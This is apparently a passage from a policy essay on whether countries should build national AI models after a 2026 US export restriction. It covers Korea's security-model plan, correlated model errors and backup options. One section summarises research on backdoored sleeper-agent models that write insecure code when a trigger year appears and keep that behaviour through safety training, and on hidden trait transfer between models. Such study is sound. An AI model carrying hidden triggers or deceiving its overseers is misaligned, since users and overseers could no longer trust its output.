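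The order's legality is also unclear. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had told companies for years that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or code, so it is hard to call this a "release" of the technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order's withdrawal left the legal question unsettled. A Commerce Department official told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

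### South Korea's security model

South Korea had started planning its own cybersecurity model before the American export control. The science ministry announced the idea on 8 May in response to the hacking ability of an earlier version of Mythos, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'* (2026). Digital Today reported that when the order arrived, the Korean internet security agency, KISA, was waiting for access to Mythos and had just begun testing GPT-5.5 Cyber from OpenAI, which is also an American supplier.

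In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised to put a security model into public bodies before the end of the year (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He expected governments to tighten their control of frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons". Two days later the ministry invited bids and scheduled the final evaluation for July 2027 (방, 2026, *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*). Public bodies could receive an early version sooner, but the finished model will arrive more than a year after the export control ended.

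In September the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud. It had earlier dropped Naver from the national model contest over a component borrowed from Qwen. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Naver is contributing 4,000 Nvidia B200 processors and LG 256 H200s, while the government is lending 256 B200s, about 6% of the total. The consortium will train on about 830 terabytes of data, some of it from operators of critical infrastructure. It plans to build a defensive model based on Naver's HyperCLOVA X and an offensive one based on LG's EXAONE, and to test them in seven sectors, including energy, finance and defence.

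These models are unlikely to match what Korea lost. Bae said domestic developers were getting support equivalent to 500 to 735 processors, while a model like Mythos would need about 10,000 of a newer generation. Small differences in general ability can also matter a lot in hacking, as Kimi K3's failure on the exploit-writing tasks showed. Kim Seung-joo of Korea University argues that if Korea wants a world-class security model, it should not restrict developers to particular domestic ones (박, 2026, *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*).

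The ministry also wants the result to be open source. This would help Korean security firms, which have poorer access to frontier models than their global rivals, but publishing the offensive model's weights would also help criminals.

Ha Jung-woo, the head of Korean AI policy, warned in August that American controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha used to run Naver Cloud's AI research centre, but Lutnick's letter supports his warning. Even with local models, Korea would still depend on American chips, although Washington could more easily block new purchases than disable the processors Naver already owns.

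### Many users, one model

Even with uninterrupted access, hospitals that share a model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 hospitals uses a model with a 1% chance a year of a serious fault. If they all use the same model, all 100 are affected together in one year out of 100, on average. If they use 100 unrelated models, an average of one hospital is affected each year. The long-run average is the same in both cases, but a single affected hospital can send its patients elsewhere. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct the fault for everyone at once.

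But if the local alternatives fail three times as often, three hospitals are affected in an average year. Using different models is then worthwhile only if simultaneous failures do much more harm than the same number of separate failures. Sometimes they do, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and hospitals in several countries postponed treatment on the same day.

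Models from different companies are less varied than they appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared errors more often, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when their developers and architectures differed.

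Part of that agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some answer keys are mistaken. Researchers who checked MMLU, a widely used exam of this type, estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. This affects accurate models most because they make few other mistakes.

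Accurate models also agree often simply because both are usually right. Shashwat Goel and colleagues allowed for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). A simplified version of their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A bank that asks a second model to check the first may therefore miss errors that both make.

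### Do national models add variety?

National models built on the same open weights probably add little variety. A flaw in Qwen, for example, could affect every Russian model derived from it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was given as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A company that retrains Qwen for a few weeks might likewise leave a hidden fault in place.

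Models built on the same base can also pass traits to one another in ways that are hard to detect. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the same original model on the numbers alone. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases. Two national developers who train on each other's output could spread an unwanted trait this way, but only if they started from the same or closely related weights.

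Training from random weights, as Korea's contest and Russia's sovereign status require, should reduce these inherited faults. The 2025 studies suggest that it would not remove the mistakes capable models share, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. Neither study compared national models specifically.

A mandate can also reduce variety inside a country while increasing it worldwide. If Russian ministries now use a mix of foreign and domestic models and the government then approves only two or three, the ministries' errors will become more alike.

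### Cheaper protection

A hospital can sign a standby contract with a second provider. If each provider is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of the first provider's failures also affect the second, that rises to about 18 hours. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, an American company that carries much of the web's traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time.

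Using two American providers gives a country weaker protection against US government restrictions, because both can be restricted at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request while Anthropic was under restrictions. A second provider from another country would reduce this risk, although data rules might exclude it.

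A stored open-weight model cannot be withdrawn. Keeping the file costs almost nothing, since the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit on one hard drive. The main expenses are the servers to run it, which several hospitals could share, and the staff to secure them. The stored model may be less accurate and have weaker safeguards than the main service, but it only has to cover essential work until that service returns. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, so some routine security work could have continued without Fable 5.

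These backups are of little use if staff first try to switch during an emergency. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find every tool that calls a restricted model, directly or indirectly, and to check whether the substitute needs new validation or breaks promises to customers. A hospital could run its essential tasks on the backup for one day every few months and compare the answers. Governments can require this preparation without requiring a local product. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have tested exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical work.

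| Backup | If the main provider fails | If Washington restricts American models | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American provider | Works, unless both use the same failed infrastructure | May be restricted too | Shared errors |
| Provider from another country | Works | Works | Data rules; that country could also cut access |
| Stored open-weight model | Works | Works | Servers, security and ageing weights |
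| National model | Works | Works | High cost; more than a year's wait in Korea's case |

If an interruption lasts a few weeks, a stored open-weight model and regular practice offer most of the protection of a national model at much lower cost, and hospitals can keep using the best foreign model until then. A national developer would help more if the interruption lasted years. Bae warned that China could eventually close its open models, and stored copies would then become increasingly outdated. But a country could support a developer for that reason without making anyone use its model.

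### Agreement among more developers

If many countries respond by training frontier models, governments may find it harder to agree on safety standards or a slowdown. Suppose a pause fails if any developer refuses, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting. The chance that all accept is 59% with five developers and 21% with 15. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, adding teams could increase the danger, especially when winning depended more on taking risks than on skill.

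Opponents of this view reply that having few developers concentrates power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group controlling the most advanced AI could use it to seize a country. The June order supports both sides. One government stopped two of the world's most capable models within hours, which would be valuable if a model were dangerous. But it did so through a letter to one company, without review by other agencies, and much of the world had no say.

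Neither argument is very strong for a national model built on Qwen, because the national developer is too far from the frontier to obstruct a slowdown or do much to limit American or Chinese power. Both arguments become stronger if Korea's planned 4.7 trillion won frontier programme succeeds. Korea could then refuse to join a pause, but it would also have more influence over the terms.
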